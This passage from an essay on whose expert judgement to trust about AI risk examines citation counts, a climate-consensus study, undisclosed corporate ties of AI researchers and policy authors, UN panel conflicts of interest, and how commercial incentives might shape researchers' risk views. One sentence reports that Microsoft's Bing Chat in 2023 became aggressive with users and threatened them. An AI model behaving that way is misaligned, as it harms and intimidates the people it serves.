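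Researchers often find papers to cite in the reference lists of other papers, so a thousand citations are not a thousand separate appraisals. CSET notes that researchers with good connections tend to cite each other, and that they more often miss work by people who are new to the field or work at lesser-known institutions.

Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the second expert more. Often, though, both experts have interests. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, for example if its members habitually exaggerate their results to win funding, because outsiders will struggle to detect it. Citation counts can't correct for such a bias, since the people citing the work would share it.

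Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which ordinary people can't check now but anyone there on that day can. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have said what was wrong can see that the car runs again after a repair. The most-cited AI researchers have an impressive record of this second kind, since they said their methods would work and the public can now use the results. That record shows that they can build AI systems, but their forecasts of AI's effects should be judged by how their earlier forecasts turned out. Predictions about what AI will be able to do in two years can be checked in two years, but nobody can build up a record of correctly predicting human extinction.

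### The climate precedent

Climate researchers have already tried to settle whom to believe by looking at publications and citations. In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (2010), Anderegg, Prall and colleagues used public documents to sort 1,372 researchers into two groups. Those counted as convinced that humans had caused much of the recent warming had worked on the physical science volume of the 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate body, or had signed one of four supportive statements. Those counted as unconvinced had signed a sceptical statement. Anderegg and colleagues then dropped everyone with fewer than 20 climate papers, which left 908 researchers, 93 of them unconvinced, according to Scientific American's *Experto Crede* (2010).

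The unconvinced were about 10% of those 908 researchers but only 2.5% of the 200 with the most climate papers, and just one was in the top 50. Anderegg and colleagues concluded from this that 97% to 98% of the most active climate researchers accepted the human contribution to warming. They also compared each researcher's four most-cited papers, which averaged 172 citations each for the convinced and 105 for the unconvinced.

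Michael Levi, who accepted the climate science, attacked the method in Slate that week. Sceptics complained that journals shut them out, which, if true, would produce the low publication counts that the study found. Anderegg and colleagues replied that nobody had produced data to support the complaint and that Google Scholar, their source, covers journals open to sceptics. They added that 30% of a sample of the unconvinced had no documented doctorate in the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of mainstream climate researchers. The doctorate figures are a better answer to Levi than any publication count, because journals don't decide who gets a doctorate.

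Levi's other main objection was that the study compared citations across fields. The top paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson, a prominent climate sceptic, had 749 citations, and several dozen climate scientists had top papers with more. Levi doubted that many scientists would consider Dyson's best work less impressive than that of 40 mostly obscure climate researchers. He suggested that climate scientists might publish more papers or cite more work in each one.

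Other critics disputed how the study had classified people. It counted Carl Wunsch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as unconvinced because a sceptical documentary had quoted him selectively. It also assumed that IPCC authors were convinced. Anderegg and colleagues replied that, of 619 IPCC authors, 117 had signed a supportive statement and only one had signed a sceptical statement. They added that the results were similar when they left out people counted as convinced only because they had worked on the report.

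The study also did not cover scientists who had neither signed a statement nor worked on the report. For their views, Anderegg and colleagues relied on surveys, including one from 2009 in which 97% of actively publishing climate researchers said that human activity was significantly changing global temperatures. This cross-check matters most because a survey can reach scientists who never sign statements.

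Much of this does not apply to AI risk. The climate researchers had studied the system they were asked about, and Anderegg and colleagues ranked them by their climate papers. AI rankings count papers on every AI topic, and most of those papers have nothing to do with risk. A later climate study was stricter and, according to its *Addendum*, counted only citations to papers that matched a search for climate change terms, so a famous meteorologist got no credit for other work. A similar ranking for AI risk would count only citations to papers about AI's risks and might put very different people at the top.

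Climate researchers were also explaining warming that had already happened, so they could test their explanations against measurements, whereas an AI catastrophe would be a future event without precedent. Finally, no survey of the most-cited AI researchers provides the cross-check that climate surveys did, since only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 replied.

### What citation counts are good for

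Citation counts still have advantages over most other ways of choosing experts. They are public, so anyone can check them, and they are hard to tailor to one dispute because they build up over decades from thousands of authors, most of whom were not thinking about AI risk when they cited a paper. A campaigner can still pick the database or speciality that gives the most convenient answer, but this is much harder after committing to both in advance.

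Citations are a better guide to authority than fame. The Reuters Institute found that company affiliations predicted how often the news mentioned AI scholars, while citation counts did not. In climate science, *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (2019) looked for the publications of 386 people who dispute mainstream climate science. Of these, 162 had no climate papers in the database it used. The other 224 had published 3,367 papers in total, compared with 12,665 for the 224 most-cited climate scientists. Even a very low citation threshold would have excluded the 162 without anyone judging their opinions.

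A citation count is more useful as a minimum requirement than as a ranking. Someone with thousands of citations for machine learning research almost certainly understands how these systems work, so their view of the risk is hard to dismiss as ignorance of the technology. But if one such researcher has 900,000 citations and another has 300,000, the difference may only reflect which methods became popular or who had the larger team. It gives little reason to prefer the first researcher's estimate of the danger.

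## What commercial ties do AI researchers have, and are they disclosed?

Estimates of how common commercial ties are in AI research range from about 10% to more than 80%, mainly because people have counted different things. In Gnewuch and Ruas's conference data, about 10% of papers acknowledged company funding. Other researchers found much higher percentages when they counted papers with at least one author employed by a company, or professors who had ever taken money from a large technology company. None of these estimates includes company shares, which can be worth far more than a grant.

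### Company authors on language papers

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted authors with company affiliations in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They downloaded nearly 67,000 papers from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences. After they discarded unreadable files and whole volumes of proceedings, 58,687 papers remained. They used software to extract each author's affiliation, then searched the affiliations for company names, such as Meta and OpenAI, and abbreviations, such as "Ltd" and "GmbH".

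Of these papers, 16,226 (27.65%) had at least one author at a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. The share was highest at the leading conferences. Over the whole period, 35% of papers at one of them, EMNLP, had a company author, compared with 18% at workshops.

In this field, about nine in ten papers with a company author also had authors from universities or other institutions. The remaining 1,574 papers had only company authors.

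Bosten and Kleinberg treat every paper with a company author as containing a conflict of interest. They define a conflict as an outside interest that tends to make a person's judgement less reliable, whether or not the person acts on it. But a professor who writes one paper with a Google employee may have no financial link to Google, so finding a company author on 27.65% of papers does not show that 27.65% of researchers have commercial ties. Papers with many authors are also more likely to include a company employee. If one author in twenty worked for a company and people teamed up at random, about 26% of six-author papers would include at least one company employee. Colleagues tend to write together, so the share of authors at companies is probably higher than one in twenty, but it could still be well below the share of papers with a company author. If teams have grown, that would also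 explain part of the rise in the share of such papers since 2018.

Across science, few people hold university and company posts at the same time. Bosten and Kleinberg cite Hottenrott and colleagues' 2021 study of 22 million articles, in which fewer than 5% of the authors who listed several affiliations combined a university with a company. Joint posts seem more common among prominent AI academics. In the Reuters Institute's study, 16% of the 300 highly cited scholars had both a university email address and an industry affiliation.

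### Professors who have taken company money

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked for ties between computer science professors and fourteen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They searched the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper's title refers to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry campaign to recruit scientists who would argue against rules on second-hand smoke.

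The study first counted grants and awards that the professors had won from these companies. It then counted any financial link, including company funding for a professor's doctoral or postdoctoral work and any past job at the companies, even as an intern or consultant. For 118 of the 267 professors, the study found too little information about grants to classify them. The headline percentages exclude professors who could not be classified.

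| Professors | Link counted | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, as a share of known cases | Possible range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (267) | Grant or award | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| All (267) | Any financial link | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| Working on AI (135) | Grant or award | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Working on AI (135) | Any financial link | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
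| Published on AI ethics (49) | Grant or award | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| Published on AI ethics (49) | Any financial link | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The low end of each range is the figure if none of the professors whose ties are unknown had a link, and the high end is the figure if all of them did. Even at the low end, more than half of the AI professors had worked for one of the fourteen companies or received money from one at some point.

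"Any financial link" is a very broad category. A professor who spent one summer at Microsoft as a student counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on Microsoft today. Abdalla and Abdalla think that repeated friendly contact with a company's view of ethics can influence people without their noticing. They say they don't mean that a graduate fellowship consciously biases someone ten years later.

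Among professors whose funding was known, 58% of those who had published on AI ethics had received a company grant, the same share as among AI professors in general. This comparison gives no sign that companies had singled out AI ethics researchers, though Abdalla and Abdalla worry that companies use grants to influence the study of AI ethics. The simpler explanation for these grants is that companies fund a lot of AI research.

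The data are also several years old and come from four elite universities, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn that the pattern can't be generalized to all academics. Casper and colleagues nevertheless reproduce a chart from the study and, in its caption, attribute such links to the "large majority" of academic computer science faculty, but the study confirmed them for 47% of faculty at those four universities.

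Some company money reaches researchers indirectly, through conferences and institutes. Abdalla and Abdalla found that NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, had taken top-tier sponsorship from at least two of the fourteen companies every year since 2015. The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, received about a third of its funding from industry. A researcher at such an institute could have an interest in keeping companies happy and still truthfully report no company grants.

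### What an affiliation leaves out

The affiliation printed on a paper shows where an author works but not what they own. Professors who start companies usually keep publishing under their university's name, so Bosten and Kleinberg's method would count their papers as academic. It would also count as academic the papers of a former company employee who had moved to a university and kept their shares. Abdalla and Abdalla's search would find the former employee only if the company was one of the fourteen it covers, and it would miss most professors' start-ups.

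Shares can give a researcher a larger financial interest in a company than a salary does. Suppose a researcher owns 0.01% of a company worth $500 billion. The holding is worth $50 million, and a scandal or a new law that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the researcher $5 million. A visiting professor paid $50,000 a year by the same company has a much smaller interest in its success, but only the professor's tie is likely to appear on a paper.

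Anthropic's filing to go public, in October 2026, will make its shares easier to value and sell once the company is listed. Staff at a private company usually have few chances to sell their shares and can only estimate what they are worth. A listed company's shares have a price every trading day, so holders can see how bad news about AI affects their wealth. They can also sell, which removes their financial interest. A researcher who left Anthropic in 2025 might therefore have a large stake one month and none the next, without any change in the affiliation on their papers.

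The filing also describes a rule meant to keep share ownership separate from certain decisions. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on the company's share structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A filing of this kind gives the stakes of directors, senior executives and the largest shareholders, but not how many shares an ordinary researcher owns.

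### The article with seventeen authors

The gap between researchers' affiliations and their commercial interests led to a dispute over *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). The paper called for strong evidence before governments commit to strict rules, and it came out during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models that the governor vetoed.

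The article lists all seventeen authors under universities or research institutes and has no statement about outside interests. Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang appear under Stanford, Ion Stoica under Berkeley, Joelle Pineau under McGill, and Gaël Varoquaux under INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. Casper and colleagues say the company affiliations of these five were missing. Pineau was a vice president at Meta, and the other four were company co-founders.

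Casper and colleagues are right on their central point, that the article left out these affiliations. By Bosten and Kleinberg's method, the article would even count as purely academic. But they also call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive that the omission can't establish. Outsiders could identify these roles, and many AI researchers would have known about them. But the article was meant to influence legislators, whose assistants probably would not have known.

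The authors added a note in October 2024 saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article expressed only their personal views. The note did not name the people or the companies, so readers could not tell whether these affiliations were jobs at large AI developers or unpaid seats on charity boards.

In July 2025 the same seventeen people and three others published a longer article on the subject, this time listing outside roles by name. The list included Li's position at World Labs and Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale. It also included roles that Casper and colleagues had not counted. Sanjeev Arora worked part-time at Meta, Yejin Choi was a consultant to Nvidia, and Sanmi Koyejo had co-founded a company called Virtue AI. If all three already had these roles in September 2024, at least eight of the original seventeen had undisclosed ties, rather than five.

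It is much harder to tell whether the ties affected what the group wrote. A high standard of evidence would probably delay costly rules, which suits AI companies. But Bommasani and colleagues also described no regulation as an extreme position, and supported transparency requirements, a possible registry of powerful models, and a system for reporting harms after models are released. Some of these would cost developers money. The article was also written jointly, so it can't show whether the authors with companies wanted something different from the rest.

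### When a donation is a commercial tie

Charitable foundations fund a good deal of research on AI risk, and their money can come with commercial interests too. Effective altruism, for example, is a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI safety. Williams, a critic of the movement, argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that it has grown too close to AI companies.

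A foundation grant counts as a commercial tie here if whoever controls the money would gain or lose substantially from what happens to an AI company. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, including $400 million in shares of one AI company. If a researcher it funds helped bring about a law that cut the share price by 10%, the foundation would lose $40 million. If it had only $10 million in the company, as part of a broad portfolio, it would lose $1 million. Calling its grants a commercial tie would then stretch the term too far, because almost every large endowment owns some technology shares.

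Where a donor's money came from matters less. Someone who made a fortune at an AI company and then sold every share has no remaining financial interest in it, although they may still have friends there. Financing a company also does not always give someone a financial interest in it. Investors get shares, but OpenAI began as a non-profit that accepted donations, and donating to it in those years did not make someone a shareholder.

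Fortune reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If a founder gives shares to a foundation and it keeps them, its grant budget will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. The foundation could avoid this by selling the shares at once and investing the proceeds elsewhere. The founder would still own part of the company, so it would also matter whether the founder or an independent board decided who got the grants.

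Researchers often won't know what shares a donor holds, and they can't adjust their opinions to suit an interest they don't know about. The donor's interest could still affect who gets funded, because a foundation might support people whose views already fit its investments. Comparing researchers' opinions before and after they received a grant would not detect this kind of selection.

### The UN's AI panel

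In 2026 the United Nations faced complaints about the independence of a new scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February, from more than 2,600 applicants, to produce yearly assessments of AI's opportunities and risks. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel says that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict.

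According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine's representative said that the expert nominated by Russia was reported to manage a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised a potential conflict of interest. Ukraine abstained from the vote.

The panel's preliminary report, published in July, named four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which was built on technology wealth. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the report gave no amounts or conditions for the donations and no declarations of individual members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They also found it unclear why the panel had given so much space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the harms of existing systems. This emphasis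 matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members, and the panel had not explained how it chose its priorities.

Tucker and colleagues had their own connections to the subject, disclosed in two short notes below the article. Dignum had belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their publisher, Tech Policy Press, had received money from the Omidyar Network.

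A more specific complaint came in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

This is a limited concession, because someone can have a conflict of interest without acting on it, and the UN's disclosure rule exists to bring such conflicts to light. Two months later, in *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) praised the panel's safeguards. He wrote that the UN had assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and had agreed on precautions where necessary, including recusal from particular decisions. Ahmed and Kahl could both be right, since the UN may have known about the conflicts and handled them properly.

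Outsiders can't judge how well the UN handled conflicts of interest on its AI panel unless they know what the panel's members declared. Tucker and colleagues describe how three other international bodies handle such declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its authors' declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemized declarations, as the medicines agency does, and to set up a committee with rules on recusal.

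Published declarations would also help show whether the panel's links to donors are commercial ties. The answer depends on whether the donors still hold shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, and on what panel members receive from them. A member has less to lose if a donor helps pay for the panel's meetings than if a donor's grant pays for the member's own laboratory.

### What authors have to declare

Most scientific disciplines expect authors to declare conflicts of interest when they publish. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the ACL's ethics code did not require this, so a language researcher might have to declare a company job when publishing in a journal but not at an ACL conference. They suggest adding a statement or a checkbox to the paper submission form.

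Abdalla and Abdalla examined 17 opinion articles on AI's effects on society published in *Nature* and *Science* since 2015. Ten had at least one author who had at some time had financial ties to one of the fourteen companies they considered. They doubt that disclosure is enough because, in their view, disclosing a conflict only tells people that a problem exists. They would rather reduce financial relationships between companies and academics, although they acknowledge that critical research on a company's systems is nearly impossible without access that the company controls.

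*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of detailed disclosure. Several of its authors work at RAND, a research institute, and its disclosure statement was written under RAND's conflict-of-interest policy. The statement explains that three authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and that two of the three co-founded it and own equity. It also lists which of the paper's recommendations could bring Irregular more business, including new rules for auditing AI companies. The paper's reviewers had to read all this before they assessed it. However, the statement does not discuss another author's employer, Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and appears only in the list of affiliations.

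Even a statement this detailed doesn't give the size of anyone's shareholding. Most papers disclose much less, and readers usually have to look elsewhere for an author's past jobs or a donor's shareholdings.

Information about researchers' commercial ties is sometimes unavailable. The UK government's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, had £27 million from government, companies and philanthropists by February 2026. One of its 60 projects is at LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, who joined the programme's advisory board in 2025. Kahl reports that a member of the House of Lords asked what interests the board's members had declared and who had stepped aside from decisions. The government replied that the board plays no part in choosing grants and that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756, but did not answer the question about declarations. Because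 the programme pools its donors' money, it would also be hard to tell how much of any grant came from companies.

These gaps affect any comparison of the opinions of researchers with and without commercial ties. In the earlier invented poll, 30% of company researchers and 50% of university researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more. Suppose these are the true rates for people with and without ties, but 30 of the 100 university researchers secretly own shares in AI companies and answer as company researchers do. Then only 44% of the university group would put the chance that high, and the difference between the groups would shrink from 20 percentage points to 14.

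Missing disclosures would usually hide part of a real difference in views between researchers with and without commercial ties, but they could also create a false one. If researchers who worry about AI were more careful to declare their shares than their less worried colleagues, researchers with ties would look more worried as a group than they are.

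## Which way would a commercial tie push a researcher's view?

A difference in opinion between researchers with commercial ties and those without would be hard to interpret even if every researcher declared every job, grant and share, because critics accuse people with ties both of playing the danger down and of playing it up. A tie could also change what people say without changing what they think, or change which harms they notice. The difference could arise without any influence from a company, because worried people may choose certain jobs, and people who work closely with the technology may learn things that worry them.

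Any influence could be deliberate or unconscious. A researcher who wants to protect the company's share price has a reason to be careful in an interview, but not in an anonymous survey, where one answer among thousands won't affect the price. If a salary or shares make a convenient belief easier to hold, the anonymous answers should shift too. An anonymous survey that found no difference between researchers with and without commercial ties would therefore count against unconscious bias, but not against deliberate spin.

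### Playing down the risk

If the public thinks AI is dangerous, governments may pass laws that cost companies money, and customers may hesitate to buy. Casper and colleagues describe a "deny and delay" playbook from past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted biased research and then argued that there was too little evidence to act on. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the subject of each, to show how little the language has changed. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about California's AI bill. They are strikingly similar, but people who sincerely found the evidence weak would use the same words.

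*Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz's history of modern AI, gives more direct evidence of the motive. Metz reports that in 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, invited Elon Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg feared that politicians would come to see companies like Facebook as a danger. Zuckerberg brought several of Facebook's AI researchers, including LeCun. This shows what an executive wanted, but the researchers may simply have agreed with him.

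If this explanation is right, researchers with ties should give lower estimates of the risk, and the difference should be greatest among those with the most to lose from regulation. The best objection is that denying the risk of extinction may not benefit a company much. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Jacobin remarks that such talk hasn't hurt business. A researcher could feel almost no pressure to play down extinction but strong pressure to play down harms that end in court. Kayser-Bril mentions a recent case about addictive design, in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against their products was too weak.

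### Playing up the risk

Other critics expect a commercial tie to push researchers towards emphasizing risk, because warnings can help attract investors. They argue that a company losing money has to persuade investors that its product will one day be worth a fortune, and that saying the product could end the world makes it sound capable of anything. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) calls these warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) adds that stories of rogue machines generate press coverage. A commentary in Fortune (2024) complains that the companies have never given a plausible, concrete account of how such a disaster could happen soon.

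The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* (2025) that promises of miracle cures and warnings of extinction both make flawed systems look all-powerful. Both feed the belief that a country must build such systems before its rivals do. A researcher could therefore be sincere and still help her employer raise money, and the employer would have a reason to give her a platform.

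If alarm about AI brings in investment, as some charge, a company researcher who calls AI dangerous is not speaking against his own interest, so his warning does not deserve extra belief on that ground.

Regulation could benefit a large company too. If complying with a licence costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends all of it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He repeated the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Some researchers also object to licensing. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, called it a "massively, colossally dumb idea" in late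 2023, according to TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*.

People on both sides of the argument about Anthropic have money in technology. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it, according to Fortune (2025).

One reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that they came before the companies had anything to sell. Like Amodei, Sam Altman gave such a warning early. In February 2015, ten months before the launch of OpenAI, which he would later lead, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But investors may have preferred founders who already talked this way, in which case their money would have amplified a sincere belief.

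Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models, but in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill. Their opposition is good evidence that AI companies don't welcome regulation in general. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and so wouldn't have helped a large company shut out small rivals. Anthropic's conduct is harder to reconcile with Sacks's accusation. It asked for changes to the bill and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, although the bill would have bound Anthropic but not most start-ups.

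The heads of some of the largest technology companies have also played down the danger. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, told *The New Yorker* that he had never worried about the technology. If alarm reliably raised money, both men had a financial reason to express it, yet neither did. A critic can answer that Microsoft and Nvidia already had plenty of customers and didn't need to impress anyone. If so, alarm should be most common at young companies that depend on investors, and it should fade as they start to earn money.

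The AI Now Institute's version is about the effects of warnings, so it does not predict this or any other difference in views. It could be true even if researchers with and without commercial ties held the same opinions.

### Silence

Employees may keep quiet about their views because they have signed confidentiality terms, or because speaking up could mean missing a promotion or losing their job or, as in Kokotajlo's case, their shares. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie met stricter versions of these rules in his research, as he explains in Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018), *STS and its Challenging Obligations*. The nuclear weapons designers he interviewed faced harsh criminal penalties for revealing secrets. Many financial firms forbid their staff to speak to the press unless someone from public relations is present, and an employee who says too much about trading strategies risks dismissal.

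Companies can withhold information that their researchers would like to share. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, sometimes became aggressive with users and even threatened them. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong.

Experts also adjust what they say to the audience when no rule requires it. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from research on foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. A journal paper reported that a model could in many cases predict exactly which farms the disease would reach. A government report completed the next year described predictions for individual farms as so uncertain that they were of limited use. The two documents shared an author, who may have changed their mind in between. But the audience had also changed, since the paper presented a new method to other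 scientists and the report reviewed how far a government department should rely on such models.

If commercial ties mainly keep researchers quiet, those at companies should differ from other researchers in what they say publicly but give similar answers in confidence. They should also speak more freely after they leave and sell their shares. Some might be hiding skepticism rather than alarm, since an employee at a company known for its warnings may keep quiet about finding them overblown.

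A general warning about AI is much safer for an employee than criticism of the employer's own systems, which is what confidentiality terms mostly restrict. Some insiders do give general warnings. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature", as 404 Media reported in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* (2025). The essay provoked Sacks. A confidential survey can record criticism that employees won't make publicly, but only if they trust it enough to answer. If the most nervous employees don't reply, the results will have non-response bias.

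### Attention

People tend to think most about the problems they work on, and companies decide what many researchers work on. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues looked for this effect in 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got half the credit.

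Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy" to find safety research. They then used a language model to check the results and sort the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories. Company research concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues also found that the companies increasingly considered existential risks from models that act on their own.

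The study's best-known figures came from a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers. The search covered high-stakes problems that arise once people are using a system, such as misinformation or errors in medical settings. These problems appeared in 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578).

| Topic of the keyword search | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
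|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies wrote about accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, twice as often as universities did. Customers notice these faults, so a company has a commercial reason to study them. Companies wrote about misinformation about a third as often as universities, with eight papers where the university rate would have produced about 23. The gap in medical papers may have little to do with money, because several of these universities have medical schools and the search terms for this topic were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician". Without the medical papers, the totals are about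 4.7% for universities and 4.0% for companies.

Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, and several of the company counts are below ten, so the rates are rough. Even if they are accurate, the gap between 4% and 6% is small compared with the share of papers that matched none of these topics, which was well over 90% in both groups. The study also counted only what companies published. Strauss and colleagues note that Google DeepMind may be holding research back for competitive reasons, so some of the missing work on misinformation may exist inside companies. A paper's topic also doesn't establish its author's view on risk, because someone who works on alignment can still think misinformation is the greater danger.

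Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of these problems partly on commercial incentives and partly on "x-risk" ideology, their term for a tradition of thought about unlikely catastrophes. They say this tradition shaped the companies and later some university centres. If people already held these ideas when they were hired, the neglect would reflect who was hired as well as the companies' influence on them.

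### Selection

According to Jones, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years or so at 10%. Jones dismisses the estimate as "criti-hype", or criticism that promotes a technology by exaggerating its power. Alternatively, people who already fear AI may apply for jobs making it safer, many of which are at companies, while people who see little danger may be more comfortable building products. Views would then differ sharply between departments even if the company hadn't changed anyone's mind.

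The mix of jobs at a company could also affect its average. In the earlier invented poll, company researchers looked less worried because the universities had a larger share of safety researchers. In Strauss and colleagues' data, 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers were about safety and reliability. That difference would make company researchers look more worried, although the category also includes topics such as privacy that have little to do with catastrophe.

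Selection doesn't always make company safety teams more worried. The most worried people may refuse to work for an AI company at all, which would leave those who are worried but think taking part does more good than harm. Selection also doesn't rule out influence, because someone hired for their opinions has a salary that depends on continuing to hold them.

### Closeness to the technology

Insiders may also worry because of what they know. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that it was too simple to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and the ignorant to fear it, and that several studies suggested a different pattern.

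The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) summarizes Mackenzie's best-known case, the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the knowledge about accuracy had doubts about it because they knew how they had arrived at it. People who relied on the missiles but had not done this work were more certain. The outsiders who opposed the technology had the most doubt. One was Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, who preferred bombers. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore starts fairly high, dips into the "certainty trough" and rises again.

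Applied to AI, this suggests that people who train large models should have more doubts about them than people who build products with them, and that hostile outsiders should have the most. The insiders' doubts would come from their knowledge, not their pay. But someone who doubts that developers can control a model has a reason to think AI more dangerous, while someone who doubts that the model is as capable as advertised has a reason to think it less dangerous. MacKenzie's pattern therefore predicts that insiders will be less certain, but not that they will expect a catastrophe.

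The best reply to MacKenzie is Myanna Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), which drew on interviews with climate modellers and observation of their work. She found that modellers were sometimes worse at spotting their models' faults than the scientists who used the models. She also found it hard to say who counted as a producer and who as a user. That problem is at least as bad in AI, where many researchers study models that other people trained. The blog post adds that doubts about missiles depended on politics as well as distance from the technology, since a supporter of bombers had his own reasons to call missiles inaccurate.

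A fair test of whether closeness to the technology or pay explains researchers' worry would compare people who know equally much but have different ties. If closeness explains it, university researchers with full access to a company's models should be about as worried as its own staff, and an accountant with the same shares as those staff should not be. Few university researchers have that access, because companies alone hold most records of how people use their systems and how those systems fail.

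### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these effects could operate at once and cancel out in the overall figures. Suppose 40% of researchers would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more if none of them had commercial ties. A company hires 100 of them, 60 to build products and 40 to work on safety. Product work lowers the share who give that estimate to 30% (18 people), and safety work raises it to 55% (22 people). The company's total is still 40 out of 100, the same as at a university where nobody has ties. A pollster who compared only the totals would conclude that ties make no difference, although they had changed views in both groups. Splitting the staff by job would reveal the difference, but the same difference could appear if researchers had chosen jobs that fit the views they already held.

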